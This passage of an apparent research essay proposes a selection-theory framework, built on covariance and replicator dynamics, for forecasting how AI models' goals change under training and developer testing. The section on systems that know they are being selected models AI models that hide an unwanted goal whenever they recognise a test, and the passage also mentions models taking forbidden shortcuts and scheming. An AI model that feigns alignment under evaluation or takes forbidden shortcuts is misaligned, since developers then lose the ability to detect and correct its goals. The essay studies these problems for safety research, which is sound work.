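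Supporters of the multilevel model add that covariance can provide the explanation instead. If pecking covaries with food, and food predicts fitness, pecking becomes more common. The model can also explain why an animal that has learned that a light signals food may ignore a tone that later accompanies the light. The tone adds no information about food, so there is no further selection.

Palmer (2021), in *On Response Strength and the Concept of Response Classes*, defends strength as a useful summary of the effects of reward, especially when many influences act on a person at once. He has also argued that the concept helps to predict behaviour and to discuss responses a person could make but hasn't. Experiments may not settle the matter. When researchers rewarded pigeons for changing location after each reward, the pigeons learned to switch. This seems to count against the idea that reward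 strengthens the last response, but a defender can say that the reward strengthened switching.

### A unit of variation and a measure of goals

A selection theory for AI goals needs a unit of variation, because a covariance has to be calculated over a population of units. For breeders the unit is an animal, and in the multilevel model it is an occasion in one animal's life. In reinforcement learning, the obvious unit is a single attempt at a task, since the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one. Mallen's cognitive patterns are closer to goals, but their influences don't add up to one.

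An attempt can serve a goal to varying degrees, but the goal belongs to the model that makes the attempt, so the theory also needs a measure of the model's goals. That measure should give the same answer when someone restates the same facts. Rescaled stated preferences fail this test because adding one outcome to the list can reverse the sign of the selection term, which would lead researchers to report opposite trends for the same models.

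Measuring a trait inside the network may help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which researchers calculate by averaging a model's internal activity over each of two contrasting groups of responses and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the model's activity along it serves as a score for a trait. The score doesn't depend on a list of outcomes, but researchers would have to check that the direction still tracks the trait as training changes the network.

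The measure must also predict behaviour in new situations, or it will miss failures like the one in CoinRun. Encouraging evidence suggests that some traits carry over predictably. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies models trained on examples of a behavioural trait in one domain, and compares how often they show the trait in that domain and in others. The relationship is often a straight line once the researchers convert the percentages to positions on a normal distribution. Suppose a rate of 50% in one domain goes with 31% in another, and the line has a slope of 1. A model with a rate of 84% in the first domain should then have a rate of about 69% in the second. However, this method predicts traits, and two models with the same trait could have different goals.

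### Fitness at several levels

Fitness has to include developers' choices as well as reward, or the theory can predict the wrong direction of change. If training doubles the odds of a goal, but models with that goal are only a quarter as likely as other models to pass the developer's tests, the odds fall by half overall.

Human choices also affected selection among the deer on Rum, where people cull some of the animals. Bonnet and colleagues predicted that births would move 2.04 days earlier over the study for females that died naturally. For culled females, they predicted a delay of 0.11 days, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. An average over all the deer hides this difference.

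Selection can also act within models and between them at the same time. The multilevel model handles this by applying the Price equation twice. The first application expresses natural selection between animals as a covariance and counts all change within each animal as transmission. The second splits that change into another covariance and a remainder. *The Generalized Price Equation* proposes a version that covers evolution, culture and learning together.

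Suppose two equally popular AI models take forbidden shortcuts on 20% and 60% of tasks. Further training rewards shortcuts and raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Meanwhile, customers move to the model that takes fewer shortcuts until it has three-quarters of the use. The average rate, weighted by use, was 40% at the start and is still 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%. Someone who tracked only the average would conclude nothing was happening. If customers then stopped switching while the same training continued, the average would start to rise.

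Such a model is also difficult to apply to real data. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, notes that the multilevel model originally covered only populations with no differences between individuals. AI models differ in size, training and design, so one set of numbers is unlikely to fit them all.

### How goals change, and where they start

The theory also needs a rule for how a training step or a self-edit changes goals. Without one, a forecast could be as wrong as the forecast for the deer, even if it got selection right. Traits can shift when nothing selects for them. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on data with no intended bias towards any animal, their probabilities of favouring particular animals still changed, often irregularly. Preferences that were more common at the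 start fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another. The paper recommends comparing any apparent effect with a run of this kind.

Training on one trait can also change others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested whether language models could predict if training on one trait would raise another, lower it or leave it unchanged. They predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64% using one of the researchers' hypotheses.

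Predicting the size of a change is harder. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for estimating a model's behaviour before training begins. In a test of whether training would give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the actual rate was 63.4%. This was better than simpler methods that looked for keywords or related meanings in the data, which predicted zero, but an error of 40 points would make a long-range forecast useless.

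Without a prior over goals, the theory can't predict which of two equally rewarded goals a model will have. Part of this prior may be readable from the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that misbehave widely after fine-tuning on narrow data such as insecure code. It uses the weights from before fine-tuning to forecast how the model's responses to a set of probes will shift. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual shifts at six checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code. The relationship was fully established by step 20, which suggests that the pattern existed before fine-tuning. However, the forecasts don't identify which datasets will cause these shifts.

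### Systems that know they are being selected

Unlike a sheep, which can't grow a finer fleece by learning what the breeder wants, an AI may change its behaviour because it has learned what it is being selected for. The theory must therefore describe what each system believes about its selection and how it acts on those beliefs. Otherwise, people using the theory will mistake pretence for a change of goals.

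Suppose 50 of 100 models have an unwanted goal. Developers run a series of tests and discard any model that reveals the goal. A model hides the goal whenever it recognises a test. On average, the 50 models recognise half the tests.

| How the 50 models recognise tests | Still present after one test | Still present after five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an even chance of recognising each test | 25 | About 2 |
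| Half recognise every test and half recognise none | 25 | 25 |

The first test gives the same result in both cases. After five tests, the unwanted goal has nearly disappeared in one case, while in the other a third of the remaining models still have it. A theory that included only the average rate of recognition would predict the same outcome for both, so a developed theory would need more than that average. It would also have to account for developers changing their tests in response, and for models learning about the new tests.

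### A prediction that could fail

A theory that supplies all of this could still fit any result, and to be useful it must rule some results out. The pigeon estimates illustrate the problem, because once the pigeons were getting more food, no pattern of pecking could have made the estimates negative.

One covariance-based prediction has already done poorly in language models. Theorists derived a formula linking changes in a model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, to the covariance between each token's log-probability and its advantage, meaning how much better than expected the result was. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the entropy changes with this covariance during training and found generally weak correlations. The researchers suspect that the formula assumes a simpler method of updating the weights than real training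 uses. If so, the formula may be correct for that simpler method but not for real training, and a formula for goals could fail in the same way.

A test for goals could follow one training run through a series of checkpoints. Before the run, researchers would choose a goal and two sets of situations that never occur in training, one for fitting the forecast and one for checking it. At each checkpoint they would measure the goal score G on both sets. They would also sample attempts at the training tasks and record each attempt's reward (r) and how far it serves the goal (z).

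Under replicator dynamics, an attempt's probability changes at the rate p(r − R), where R is the average reward. The average of z therefore changes at the rate Σ p(r − R)z, which is Cov(r, z). This gives the reward-driven change in training, and the forecast for the next checkpoint is

G′ = G + k Cov(r, z) + d

where d is the change in a control run with the rewards shuffled among attempts, so that the goal has no systematic effect on reward. The number k says how much of the selection in training carries over to the goal score in new situations. It plays a role like that of heritability, although it also depends on the size of the training steps and can exceed 1.

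For example, suppose G rises from 0.20 to 0.30 between the first two checkpoints, the covariance is 0.04, and the control run rises by 0.02. Then k is (0.10 − 0.02)/0.04 = 2. If the covariance at the second checkpoint is only 0.01, the forecast for the third is 0.30 + (2 × 0.01) + 0.02 = 0.34. Someone who expected the last rise to repeat would predict 0.40. Researchers would compare the errors of both forecasts over many checkpoints and several runs, using the second set of situations. If the covariance didn't improve the forecasts, this version of the theory would fail.

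CoinRun shows why k matters, because coin-seeking and end-seeking have the same covariance with reward in the original levels. If the coins were moved in the first set of situations, k would be near zero for coin-seeking and much larger for end-seeking. Fitting k would show which goal was growing but not why. A theory with an adequate prior would predict k before training began.

The researchers should also change the reward partway through some runs, so that attempts serving the goal earn less, and check whether G falls as forecast. This would guard against mistaking a correlation for a cause, as in assuming that a heavy fairy-wren survived because of its weight. Hajduk and colleagues consider the breeder's equation more plausible for artificial selection because breeders choose animals by the trait itself. A model may also recognise the test situations, so a steady score could still be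 the result of consistent pretence.

### Whether to leave goals out

Much of this difficulty comes from the goal score, so one proposal is to drop it and model only behaviour. Harris already avoids intentional language in his theory of self-designing AIs. Researchers can count shortcuts, broken promises or deleted files without deciding what goals a model has, and two observers will usually get the same count. A goal inferred from past behaviour can't explain that behaviour without circularity, and the same is true of response strength.

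Forecasts can be accurate without referring to goals. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a description of the data and a short trial run to predict how well a model will perform after fine-tuning. On 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of the predictions were within 3 percentage points of the true score. However, every run used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the method forecasts performance, which is easier to define than misbehaviour in an unfamiliar setting.

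Opponents of the proposal answer that forecasts beyond the training distribution need some compact description, and that a goal is a natural choice. A list of the moves a CoinRun agent made in its training levels can't be used to predict what it will do when the coin is behind it, but "it tries to reach the end" gives a prediction for every level, including levels nobody has built. Brown and Young's maze agents support this view, since one score per object predicted most of their choices between new pairs.

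A behaviourist can accept the need for a compact description but deny that it must be a goal. A persona vector is compact, and so is a general tendency to move right. Calling either of them a goal may add only the expectation that the system will find new ways to reach the same outcome, but that expectation is a prediction. If the usual route to the end of a game level is blocked, an agent with a tendency to move right should press against the obstacle, while one with the goal of reaching the end should look for a way round, if it can.

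Researchers could settle case by case whether a selection model needs a goal score. They would fit one model with the score and one without it to the same checkpoints, then compare their forecasts in new situations. I expect a model based on behaviour alone to be enough for many routine forecasts, where deployment resembles training.

 

Scheming is the hardest case for a model without goals, because a schemer's training record contains no examples of the behaviour developers most need to forecast. A goal score could in principle forecast that behaviour, but developers would have few safe opportunities to check its forecasts.
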